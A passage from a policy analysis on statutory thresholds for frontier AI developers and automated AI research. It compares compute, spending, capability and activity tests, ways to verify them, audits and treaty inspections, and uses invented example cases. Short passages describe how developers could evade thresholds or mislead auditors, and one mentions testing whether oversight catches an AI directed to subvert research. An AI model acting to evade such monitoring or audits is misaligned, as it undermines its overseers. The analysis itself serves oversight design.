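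The FRONTIER Act handles this case badly. Its lowest tier has no revenue requirement, so the laboratory in the table would have to report serious safety incidents. But it would have to produce a transparency report only when it deployed a model outside the company, and the duties on internal use begin at the "large" tier, which has a revenue requirement. The laboratory could therefore spend $6 billion on automated research without publishing a safety framework or hiring an auditor. The Commerce Secretary could still restrict its internal use of a model by emergency order, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill would give the government little routine information to support that finding.

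Changing "and" to "or" in the bill's definition of a large developer would fix this, but the definition would then also cover companies with $50 million in revenue and small research budgets. A drafter could instead delete the revenue condition, as Ball's draft does. The condition adds little to a law about research, since a company can spend a billion dollars on research agents whether the money comes from customers or investors.

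The exact revenue threshold makes little difference to the biggest developers. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst's page that cites the company's prospectus, Anthropic recognised about $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it earns $500 million in less than three days.

For companies near the threshold, the definition of revenue matters more. AI companies often announce annualised revenue, which projects a recent period over a whole year. A start-up whose only revenue in a year was $50 million in December has annualised revenue of $600 million, which is above California's threshold, even though its actual revenue for the year is far below it. The Information (2026) reported in March that the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic had drawn scrutiny of how they calculate such figures. A statute should therefore refer to revenue recognised under ordinary accounting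 rules.

California counts all of a company's revenue, while Anthropic's framework counts only revenue derived from AI. Under California's definition, a supermarket chain that trained one frontier model would be a large developer because of its grocery sales. Anthropic's definition avoids this, but someone would have to decide how much of a social network's advertising revenue comes from the AI that selects the ads.

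### Whose spending counts, and on what

A company could try to stay below a spending threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in bankruptcy, labour and banking law. They also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

The definition of an affiliate needs care. Ball's draft includes any company that directly or indirectly owns at least 25% of another's voting interests or otherwise has a controlling influence over it. The July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as a company that controls another "through an intermediary", or is controlled in the same way. On a literal reading, a parent that owns a laboratory directly isn't its affiliate, so the parent's billions in revenue wouldn't count and a laboratory with no sales of its own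 would stay out of the higher tiers. The drafters almost certainly meant to include direct control.

AI laboratories sometimes get computing power from the companies that invest in them. If a cloud company provides $1.5 billion of computing time in exchange for 20% of a laboratory's shares, the laboratory pays no cash, and the investor's stake is below Ball's 25% line. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "paid or incurred", so lawyers could dispute whether issuing shares is a payment. If a government or a wealthy founder lent the chips for free, the laboratory might have no expense to report.

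A statute could avoid the problem by valuing all the computing used for research at market rental prices, whoever owns the chips. That would bring back some of the work of counting compute, but for the whole company rather than for each model.

Suppose a laboratory buys $1.5 billion of chips for AI development and writes off their cost evenly over five years. Its accounts show an expense of $300 million a year, or $900 million over 36 months, which is below a $1 billion threshold. The FRONTIER Act would count the whole $1.5 billion at once, because it counts amounts paid "without regard to whether such amounts are expensed, capitalized, deducted, or amortized". Ball's draft counts "GAAP-recognized expenditures", meaning those recorded under standard American accounting rules, but doesn't specify whether that means the purchase price or the yearly expense.

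**Research and other work.** The same chips can serve customers during the day and run experiments at night. Ball's draft counts spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research, which could mean that a $900 million cluster counts in full if research takes 55% of its time and not at all if research takes 45%. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "attributable" to AI development, which suggests dividing the cost, so the same change would lower the counted amount only from $495 million to $405 million. Companies would then have less reason to schedule work so that research stays just under half.

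Ball's draft counts only work on broadly capable models, while the FRONTIER Act counts spending on any artificial intelligence. A carmaker that spent $1.2 billion on self-driving software would meet the Act's spending test, but the Act would cover it only if it also trained a frontier model.

Compute counts for a distilled model can leave out the compute used to train its teacher model, a gap that *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) calls the "distillation loophole". A company-wide spending total closes this gap if the company trained both models, but not if it distilled another company's model.

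Under Ball's draft, a newly covered developer has 120 days to publish its framework, starting when its audited accounts first show that it has crossed the threshold. A developer that crossed it in May 2027 might not have audited accounts until March 2028, so its framework would be due in July 2028, 14 months after the crossing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the totals are checked every month, and a new large developer has 90 days once the Act's first year has passed. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording can apply even earlier because it includes planned spending, which a regulator could establish from budgets and chip orders.

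### Companies that a size test gets wrong

A small company may find a training method that makes large budgets unnecessary. For example, a company with 40 researchers and $60 million a year might use agents to discover a method that needs a hundredth of the usual compute. Its spending would be too low for any of the size tests above to cover it, although it might build a better research agent than its largest competitors.

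One reply is that the company would need many more chips to exploit its discovery, and buying them would put it over a spending threshold. This is plausible if progress depends on large experiments and millions of agents, but a sufficiently efficient method would remove the need for those chips. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities might spread well beyond the largest companies. They argue that the leading developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, but admit they have no very good answer for other developers.

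Falling costs will make this gap larger. If each year chips give 1.4 times as much computation per dollar and better methods cut the compute needed threefold, as in the earlier estimates, a training programme that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $57 million of it in two years. Ball and Ramakrishnan are probably right that a spending threshold needs fewer updates than a compute threshold if the aim is to follow the leading companies, but it quickly becomes outdated if the aim is to cover everyone who can reach a fixed level of ability. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the Act's revenue and spending figures but not lower them in response to falling costs.

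A size test can also cover a large company whose work is harmless. For example, a test based only on AI spending would cover a drug company that spends $1 billion on models that predict the shapes of proteins. Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid most such cases by counting only research on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. Their test would still cover a large developer of customer-service chatbots, even one that never let an agent run an experiment. The burden would be modest if the company mainly had to report how much research it had automated, since the report would be short, but making it pay for continuous outside assessment would be hard to justify.

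State-run and non-profit laboratories may have no revenue in the ordinary sense. A government may fund a laboratory from its budget, and it is debatable whether a charity's donations are "gross revenue". A spending test covers both kinds of laboratory more reliably, provided the statute's definition of a developer includes public bodies. But the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so a federal laboratory could still fall outside much of the bill however much it spent.

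Drafters can correct some of these errors by pairing the size test with a technical one. A rule that applies only to developers meeting both tests excludes the drug company, but it also excludes the start-up with a million copies of a mid-sized model. That model is below the compute thresholds in both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework, so neither would cover the start-up however much it spent running its agents. A rule that applies to developers meeting either test would cover the start-up because of its spending. It could also cover the 40 researchers if the technical test measured research ability rather than training compute, but someone would first have to know that their agent was worth testing.

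Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider applying the law to a whole company, including its security, smaller models and internal research, if any one of its models exceeds a compute threshold. They think this could be a sensible step towards a full test of company size. The rule would cover a large laboratory with no revenue, which would take on the full set of duties once it started training a model above the threshold, whoever paid for the chips.

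## Checking whether a threshold has been crossed

Company size is the easiest of these tests for an outsider to check, because accountants already audit the revenue and spending of large companies. The other tests depend on facts that few outsiders see, such as how many operations a training run took, what an unreleased model can do, and how much of the research is done by AI agents.

### What developers and cloud providers know

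The developer has the best evidence about its own training runs. Its scheduling software records which chips ran each job and for how long, and its training program records the model's size and the number of tokens. But a developer near a threshold has a reason to prefer a low figure. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on figures that companies report themselves. None of them set up an independent technical way to check that a figure is right or that a company has disclosed all its runs.

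An inspector with access to the logs could catch many errors by comparing them with the company's report. A run of 8 × 10^25 operations would take about 56 million chip-hours on the chips in the earlier examples. If a company reports a run of that size but the logs show 90 million chip-hours, either the report is too low or the chips achieved only about 25% of their peak speed. Hardware failures and program crashes can slow a run this much, but the company should be able to show when they happened.

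When a company rents chips, the cloud provider keeps a second set of records for billing, which covers the type and number of chips, the hours and the network use. *Hardware-Level Governance* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. A warning at a quarter of the American threshold would come at about 17 million chip-hours.

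These records are less useful when the developer owns its data centres, because the developer and the provider are then the same company and the second set of records is no longer independent.

### Estimates from public facts

Outsiders without access to records have to estimate a model's training compute. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are off by an average factor of 2.2 in either direction, so an estimate of 8 × 10^25 FLOP gives a range from 3.6 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26, which includes the American threshold. The method is more useful for a model estimated at 10^27 FLOP, which would be above the threshold even if the true figure were a quarter of that.

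Electricity use provides another estimate of computation. If a data centre draws a steady 70 megawatts for 90 days, and each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the site has about 50,000 chips. At 20% utilisation they would perform 7.8 × 10^25 operations in that time, and at 60% they would perform 2.3 × 10^26. Electricity readings also don't show whether the chips were training a model or simulating the climate. *Hardware-Level Governance* found no published study of how often power readings would produce false alarms.

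### What is ready

*Hardware-Level Governance* rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling compute. The table gives its ratings for the methods that matter most for checking a threshold. "Near-term" methods need engineering but no fundamental research, and methods that "need research" are plausible but have no working prototype.

| Method | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Ready |
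| Inspections of data centres | Ready |
| Software that recognises training from power and network use | Ready if the operator cooperates, otherwise near-term |
| Electricity monitoring | Ready for finding large sites, near-term for identifying AI work |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term |
| Registers of advanced chips | Near-term |
| Tamper-resistant counters on chips | Needs research |
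| Cryptographic proof of how a model was trained | Needs research |
| Training runs that several governments must approve cryptographically | Speculative |

The ratings are one author's reading of published work, so secret projects at chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further along.

Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging rather than to resist tampering. A regulator could use them with a cooperative company, but they would be weak evidence in a dispute. A purpose-built meter would take up little room on the chip. One design uses 10,000 small security circuits with fewer than 40,000 transistors each, which in total is at most 0.5% of the transistors on an H100.

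The bigger obstacle is time. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began now, that would take until at least mid-2032. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, it will have fallen by a factor of about 400 by then. Regulators could count operations exactly, but a system trained with the threshold amount of compute would be far more capable than one trained with the same amount today.

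A proof of training would let a verifier check a developer's records by repeating part of the training. The developer saves the model's parameters at regular intervals and records the data used in between. The verifier then picks some intervals at random, repeats the training for each and checks that the resulting parameters match. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations has 1,000 intervals, and the records for 5% of them are false. Repeating 60 intervals gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, and costs about $8 million at the rental price assumed earlier. Researchers haven't yet shown that existing versions of this method are secure.

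### Confirming a run and ruling one out

Even a perfect proof would only confirm the run that the developer declared. A regulator needs good evidence of one large run, such as logs of 50,000 chips working on the same job for 90 days, to show that a company has crossed a compute threshold, but to show that it hasn't, the regulator has to account for nearly everything the company's chips did besides the declared run.

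Suppose a company has 500,000 chips, which provide about 4.4 billion chip-hours a year. A run of 10^26 operations would use only 1.6% of them. The regulator would therefore have to account for more than 98% of the company's chip time to rule out such a run, and more than 99.8% to rule out a run of 10^25, the EU's threshold. Smaller companies are easier to clear. A company with 3,000 of these chips and no rented ones couldn't perform 10^26 16-bit operations in a year even if every chip ran at peak speed the whole time.

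Companies sometimes spread training over several sites, for instance because no single site has enough chips or electricity. If three data centres each perform 4 × 10^25 operations for the same model, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, but each operator's records cover only a third of it. Somebody has to match the three sets of records to one model without counting any work twice. This is fairly easy if the developer gives all the sites a single identifier for the run, but harder if the sites are in different countries whose regulators don't share information.

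*Hardware-Level Governance* reports that start-ups have trained models across continents at ordinary internet speeds, but so far only models with up to 10 billion parameters, and that nobody knows whether such methods can work for the largest runs. If they can, a regulator could no longer assume that a large run needs one large, visible site.

### Telling training from inference

Because compute thresholds mostly leave out inference, a regulator also has to know whether chips were used for training or inference. During pre-training, thousands of chips exchange updates and draw fairly steady power for weeks. Chips serving customers work more independently, and their load rises and falls with demand.

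*Hardware-Level Governance* reports that software using such signals recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in tests on ten kinds of model. The software would still raise many false alarms if training is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large computing jobs are training runs, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It would flag 19 of the training runs and 49 other jobs, so most of the flagged jobs wouldn't be training.

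Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction because it mixes the two kinds of work. When a model attempts its practice tasks, the chips do much the same computation as when it answers a customer. Only the updates that follow look like training. In the earlier table of counting rules, the hypothetical model used 7.6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, fine-tuning and updates. Its trial runs and private synthetic data brought the total to 1.01 × 10^26. Even if its measurements were accurate, software that counted only the work that looks like training could put the model below a legal threshold of 10^26 that it had in fact crossed.

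Only the developer's records can settle such a case, because they link each attempt to the model that later trained on it. An inspector could trace a sample of the training data back to the machines that generated it.

To enforce a law limiting the compute used by research agents, regulators would have to measure inference itself. In September 2026, Ansari, who also wrote the hardware study, rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference and found that 15 rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. These might still not satisfy a regulator, because the technology depends on the cooperation of the company running the model. It is reasonable to assume a company will cooperate when it is billing customers, but less so when the technology is used to limit the company's own research.

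### Access to unreleased models

People testing a model's research ability need access to the version the company uses internally. A tester who buys access like any other customer can't examine a model that hasn't been released. Even after release, the public version may refuse some requests that the internal version accepts.

To check whether a model is above a legal threshold, testers would need the internal version, with the scaffold and inference budget that the company's own researchers use. They would also need complete transcripts, to see whether the model cheated or failed for some trivial reason, and a way to confirm that the model they tested is the one the staff use. The company could help by recording a digital fingerprint of both models' parameters, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters them.

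Existing standards require less. The AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, AEF-1, sets conditions for evaluators' access to systems, data and documentation. Bodkin and colleagues point out that it doesn't require access to the underlying code, the development process or the people who built the system. An evaluator could meet the standard and test a model thoroughly without learning that the company had a stronger one.

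Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The first level is the best of current practice. The second is their near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more non-public information and examine the whole company, including how it allocates its compute. According to Bodkin and colleagues, a second-level audit would take months and include interviews with staff. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the top two levels weren't yet feasible. For now, a finding that a company has no model above a capability threshold depends partly on the company's honesty.

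Such a finding may also be out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and they want the conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For a test of research ability, the conditions could include the model's parameters, its scaffold and its inference budget.

### Records of automated research

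An activity test depends on records of everyday work. Code logs record who submitted each change. Agent logs record what a person asked an agent to do, which tools the agent used and who approved the result. Compute allocation records show how many chips each project received.

An auditor needs all of these records because any one of them can be misleading on its own. Suppose the code log lists an employee as the author of a new training method. The agent log shows that an agent wrote it after a one-line request and that the employee approved it 40 seconds later. The allocation records show that the agent first ran 300 experiments on 2,000 chips. With only the code log, an auditor would count the whole project as human research.

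Companies sometimes have their own models grade this evidence, as Anthropic did for its index of automated research, because there is too much of it for people to read. If a company's agents complete 100,000 pieces of work in a month and a person needs five minutes to rate each one, rating them all would take about 50 full-time employees. A model can do it overnight, but it may miss the same problems as the agents it is grading. Switching to a newer grading model may also change the reported share of automated work even if the research hasn't changed.

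An outside auditor can check the grades with a fairly small sample. Suppose the company's model grades 26% of the work as AI-led. The auditor picks 400 pieces of work at random and has people rate them without seeing the model's grades. This takes about 33 hours and gives a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. If the human raters found 45%, the auditor would know something was wrong with the model's grades or the instructions. The sample is only useful if the company gives the auditor a complete list of the work to choose from.

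Auditors can also check whether a company's monitoring works. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a proposal by Chan and others that companies direct an AI system to subvert their research process and see whether their oversight systems catch it. If the oversight systems miss most of these planted cases, a report of very few real incidents is poor evidence that few occurred.

### The audit arrangements of 2026

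In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. At a meeting with the administration on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

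The auditor deadline is an agreed target, not a legal requirement, and it applies only to the companies that signed the accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls it nonbinding.

The auditors will assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. That task doesn't include counting training compute or measuring how much research AI has automated, so an auditor could find that every control works without learning whether the company has a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

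Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies will therefore choose their own auditors. To keep companies from picking lenient auditors, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry.

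Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged in September to have outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator could learn about unreleased models and watch how researchers use their agents, both of which a visiting tester might miss. But under a voluntary arrangement, the company can limit what evaluators see and what the public learns, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence.

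Neither these arrangements nor the Illinois law that requires annual audits from 2028 clearly obliges an auditor to check whether a developer is covered. The accord doesn't need such a check because it applies only to companies that have signed it. In Illinois, a company that believes it is outside the law has no reason to hire an auditor. If it has miscounted, the mistake will probably be discovered only if a regulator looks at other evidence, such as cloud providers' records, or if an employee reports it.

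### Domestic regulators and rival states

Legislators can give a domestic regulator the power to demand more evidence, so it doesn't need perfect evidence. It can compare a company's report with its cloud provider's records, inspect the data centre, question staff and seek penalties for false statements. *Hardware-Level Governance* concludes that domestic reporting and licensing can work with methods available now or soon. Their main weakness is that a national regulator has little power over computing done abroad.

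In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes how such checks could become stricter over time. Companies would first notify the government of large runs, then auditors would receive regular reports on how the largest data centres are used, and eventually inspectors would visit. One proposal for the second stage is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was being used for.

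In a treaty between rivals such as the United States and China, neither side can order the other's companies to hand over their records, and the other government might help a company mislead the inspectors. Cloud records, which are among the best evidence in domestic regulation, are therefore of little use in a treaty. According to *Hardware-Level Governance*, the methods that suit a treaty best include on-chip counters and proofs of training, which are among the least mature. Inspections are available now, but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

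A method for checking where chips are could be ready fairly soon. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. This would help both sides track declared chips, but not what the chips are computing.

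*Hardware-Level Governance* recommends designing treaty hardware so that tampering leaves traces inspectors can find later, rather than trying to make tampering impossible. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the same standard for nuclear material. But chips are harder to trace than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and anyone who has a copy of a model's parameters can make another.

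Belfield proposes a similar agency for AI, backed by an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries whose regulation the agency has certified. This plan relies on a few countries and companies controlling the supply of these chips. *Hardware-Level Governance* estimates that they could lose this control between about 2032 and 2036, roughly when on-chip counters might become widespread. Belfield expects that building these institutions could take years or decades.

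A treaty on automated research would be harder to verify than one on large training runs, because research agents do most of their work through inference. Ansari found no adequate way to govern inference by a highly capable state running its own models. Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre and perhaps confirm that no large pre-training run was under way, but they would find it much harder to prove that the chips weren't running a million copies of an AI researcher.

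## Combining the tests in one statute

No single test is both easy to check and a close measure of automated research. A statute can combine tests to make up for some of their weaknesses, and how it combines them can matter more than the numerical thresholds it sets.

### "And" and "or"

A system must meet every test in a definition that joins them with "and", so adding a test narrows the law. Meeting any one test is enough if they are joined with "or", so adding a test widens it.

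Suppose each of two tests misses 20% of the dangerous systems and wrongly catches 10% of the harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

| Structure | Dangerous systems missed | Harmless systems caught |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 20% | 10% |
| Both tests, joined by "and" | 36% | 1% |
| Both tests, joined by "or" | 4% | 19% |

In practice, joining tests with "or" helps less than this because the tests often fail on the same cases. For example, a compute threshold and a spending threshold both miss a start-up with a small model.

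California's SB 1047 originally joined its tests with "or", but the legislature changed this to "and" when it replaced the performance test with a cost requirement. The Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the first version guarded against covering too few models as methods improved, and the second against covering too many as computing became cheaper.

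Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives, a company has the duties of a large developer only if it meets all six conditions. It must meet both size tests and have a model that meets the compute test and all three conditions for a foundation model.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that crosses the compute threshold normally falls in the systemic-risk class, but the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

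### Presumptions

Under a presumption, the law treats something as true until somebody disproves it. This matters most when the evidence is unclear. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 to over 270 hours. On that evidence, a regulator who had to prove that the horizon was above 40 hours would probably lose, and so would a developer who had to prove that it was below.

A statute can reasonably put the burden of proof on the developer when the developer has most of the evidence and the duties are modest. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the government when it wants to stop a company from developing or using a model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Commerce Secretary would have to justify this kind of emergency order at a hearing if the developer requested one. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary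 made a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

A drafter who uses a presumption also has to specify what evidence can overturn it and which duties apply in the meantime. Otherwise, a company with a harmless model could spend a year waiting for an answer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators with technical knowledge could grant quick exemptions from audits, although they expect some errors to remain.

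### Two-stage rules

A two-stage rule uses a cheap test, such as a compute threshold, to decide which models must take an expensive one. Suppose a thorough test of research ability costs $1 million per model. Testing the more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face would cost over $80 billion, nearly all of it wasted. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 77 released models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Testing those would cost $77 million, and testing only the 24 above 10^26 FLOP would cost $24 million.

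Bommasani and colleagues conclude that if policymakers use training compute at all, it may work best as this kind of first filter. But a two-stage rule is still an "and" rule, because the heavier duties apply only to systems that meet both tests. The first test should therefore be broad, because the second can't catch a dangerous model that the first missed.

The first test should also use facts that someone other than the developer can check, such as audited accounts or a cloud provider's bills. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that when companies alone decide whether a rule applies to them, many may conclude that it doesn't.

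### What belongs in the statute

*Legal Considerations* describes an approach in which the legislature puts a broad definition in the statute and an agency writes a more detailed one. The statutory definition has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court. The agency can update its own definition but generally can't use it to override the statute.

Executive Order 14110 used a similar arrangement. It described dangerous general models in words and used 10^26 operations only as a temporary threshold. The U.S. House text of the AI Incident Reporting Act has no temporary threshold. The Commerce Secretary would have 180 days to set thresholds and designate models, and no developer would have to report anything until then.

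A statute can also state what the agency's thresholds should achieve. The FRONTIER Act requires a Commerce official to choose thresholds that cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude others. But the official may only raise the thresholds, so the official couldn't lower them to cover developers of small models that became dangerous.

**Capability metrics.** *Legal Considerations* suggests that general descriptions of an ability suit statutes, while specific measurements suit regulations. S. 4656, a U.S. Senate bill, uses a general description when it lists "automated research and development toward increasingly powerful artificial systems" among the matters that call for notice to a federal department. An agency could turn that description into a specific set of tasks with a passing score, and replace the tasks when they became too easy.

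Deployment context, such as the number of users or the kind of customer, can show what harm a model might do, but *Legal Considerations* doubts that it can define a frontier model by itself. For automated research, asking whether the developer uses the model to build other AI systems would be more useful than counting its users.

*Legal Considerations* quotes provisions that treat the developer's state of mind differently. Executive Order 14110 covered companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" a large model. SB 1047's final version used the cost of training "as reasonably assessed by the developer", so an honest and careful mistake could keep a model outside the bill. Its earlier version used the performance that "could reasonably be expected", whatever the developer itself expected.

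The AI Incident Reporting Act requires a report when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that a listed event has occurred. Suppose a company's researchers have casually mentioned that their agent finishes week-long projects alone, but nobody has tested whether it does. The company could say it held no belief either way. A rule covering what a developer "knew or should have known" would make that defence much weaker, because a careful company would have followed up the remarks.

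A "should have known" standard has a drawback too, because a small company may not know how much testing a court would expect and might either test too much or avoid the work altogether. A clearer approach is to make coverage depend on facts and require specific tests, then take the developer's knowledge into account in the penalty. The AI Incident Reporting Act already lists "the degree of culpability" and good-faith efforts among the factors for penalties.

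### Five invented cases

The cases below show how the tests differ when applied to the same systems. Each system belongs to a different company.

- **Case A** is a general model that a large company sells to the public, including in Europe. People still direct most of the company's research.
- **Case B** is a general model that a large company trained heavily for research and uses only internally.
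- **Case C** is a general model with 30 billion parameters that a start-up distilled from a larger one. The start-up runs 20,000 copies to look for better training methods.
- **Case D** is a model that only produces chip layouts. A chip manufacturer uses it to design faster AI chips.
- **Case E** is a system of five models that work together on research inside a mid-sized company. One general model plans the work, and four specialised models write code, run experiments, read results and check for errors.

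The next table gives the figures assumed for each case. The third column is the chance that the system completes, in one attempt and with the company's best scaffold, a research task that would take a skilled person 40 hours. The fourth is the share of the company's computing for AI research used for experiments that AI agents designed and started.

| Case | Training compute, in FLOP | Success on 40-hour tasks | Computing for agents' experiments | AI research spending in 36 months |
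|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^26 | 27% | 20% | $15 billion |
| B | 6 × 10^25 | 67% | 70% | $15 billion |
| C | 10^24, including running the teacher | 23% | 90% | $50 million |
| D | 3 × 10^23 | 0% | 0% | $150 million |
| E | 8 × 10^24 for each model | 60% | 60% | $600 million |

These figures assume that testers can measure success on 40-hour tasks, which current tests can't do reliably. They also assume that nobody cheats or miscounts.

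The six tests are as follows:

- **The 10^26 line** covers any single model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- **The EU presumption** applies to a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.
- **The foundation-model test** requires broad training data, a general design and adaptability to many tasks.
- **The capability criterion** requires success on at least half of the 40-hour tasks.
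- **The activity criterion** requires that agents' experiments take more than half of the company's computing for AI research. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would let a federal agency ask companies for similar information, but it sets no threshold, so this one is arbitrary.
- **The developer criterion** requires at least $1 billion of spending on AI research in 36 months, as in Ball's draft statute.

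| Case | 10^26 line | EU presumption | Foundation-model test | Capability criterion | Activity criterion | Developer criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| B | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| D | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| E | No | No | One model of five | Yes | Yes | No |

A statute that joined all six tests with "and" would cover none of the five cases. Joining them with "or" would cover every case except D, but the foundation-model test alone would also bring in a huge number of harmless models.

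The first three tests and the developer criterion cover A because it is a big general model from a big company. The capability and activity criteria leave it out because it usually fails at week-long research and people direct most of the company's experiments. A law meant to deal with weapons or cyberattacks may be right to cover A, but if the law is only about automated research, A needs little more than regular testing.

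**B** used 40% less compute than the American threshold, but its research training made it much better at research than A. B is above the EU's threshold, but whether the AI Act covers it is disputed, because the Act may not apply to a model that never goes on the market. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a foundation model can include internal models, but the bill wouldn't cover B as a frontier model because B used too little compute.

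**C** meets the activity criterion but not the capability criterion, because one copy succeeds only 23% of the time. If the start-up could make three independent attempts at each task and recognise a correct answer, its success rate would be about 54%. A capability test that allowed three attempts would cover C, but it would also cover A, whose success rate would rise to about 61%.

The start-up is too small for the developer criterion. At the speeds assumed earlier, running 20,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each takes about 600 chips in total. With another 1,400 chips for experiments, the start-up's computing costs about $35 million a year. An activity criterion based on the amount of computing rather than its share could easily miss C.

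**D** fails every test although it might speed up AI progress at many companies. If its designs made chips 20% faster, every developer that bought them could do 20% more computation with the same number of chips. The capability criterion misses D because it measures the ability to do research in software, which D lacks. The AI Incident Reporting Act's phrase about accelerating the engineering of advanced AI systems might cover D if the Commerce Department counted chips as part of those systems, but the word "unprompted" could still exclude it.

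D also shows why a size test has to specify which spending counts. Bommasani and colleagues caution against ordinary measures of company size because these measures can miss small AI laboratories with influential models and include huge companies from other industries. The chip manufacturer would far exceed a threshold for total revenue, but it spends little on training AI.

**E** meets the capability criterion only if testers examine all five models together. For example, the planning model alone might succeed at 20% of the tasks and the whole system at 60%. Testers who examined each model separately would then find nothing to regulate. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI to include systems as well as models, so their definition could cover a case like this. The models' combined compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below the American one.

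### An illustrative definition

The following definition has two stages. It is only an illustration, and its figures are no better justified than those in existing laws.

A statute could combine the tests as follows. A developer must test its AI systems for research ability every year if it has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations or has spent more than $500 million on AI research in the past 36 months. The law covers any system that completes at least half of a set of AI research tasks in one attempt each, where each task would take a skilled person 40 hours. For developers that must test, the law also covers the systems that run AI agents if those agents design and start experiments that use more than half of the developer's computing for AI research. Testers must use the developer's best scaffold and the amount of computing per task that its own researchers use. A system may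 consist of several models, and the rules apply even if the developer never releases it. If any credible test puts a system above the threshold for coverage, the law presumes that the result is correct until the developer proves otherwise. The regulator chooses the tasks and may raise or lower the figures.

A system can meet the first stage through either compute or spending, and the second through either ability or activity. The heavier duties apply only if it meets both stages. The definition doesn't depend on what a developer knew, because a company above either the compute or the spending threshold has to test whether or not it suspects anything.

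Suppose legislators want the law to cover B, C and E. The definition covers B first because of its compute and spending, and then because of its research ability. It covers E because the company spends more than $500 million and testers examine the models together. E is only narrowly covered, since a company with the same system and a budget 20% smaller would not have to test.

**A** has to take the test but avoids the heavier duties. At the rental price assumed earlier, training A costs about $417 million, so a $1 million test adds about 0.25%. The presumption could still wrongly impose the heavier duties on A. If A scored 55% under another credible scoring method, perhaps one that counts cheating as success, the company would have those duties until it could show that the higher score was wrong. Removing the presumption would avoid this, but would also help developers of dangerous systems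 whenever the evidence was unclear.

**C** is the clearest mistake. Agents direct nearly all of the start-up's research, but the second stage never applies because the company is below both first-stage thresholds.

Legislators could fix this by also covering every company that uses more than 500 chips to run research agents. Suppose 300 small companies meet that condition and five of them have models like C. Testing all 300 would cost $300 million a year, or $60 million for each such model found. C's developer would pay $1 million for the test, compared with the $1.4 million it spent training the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that small start-ups unable to undergo even a basic audit might decide not to launch their products.

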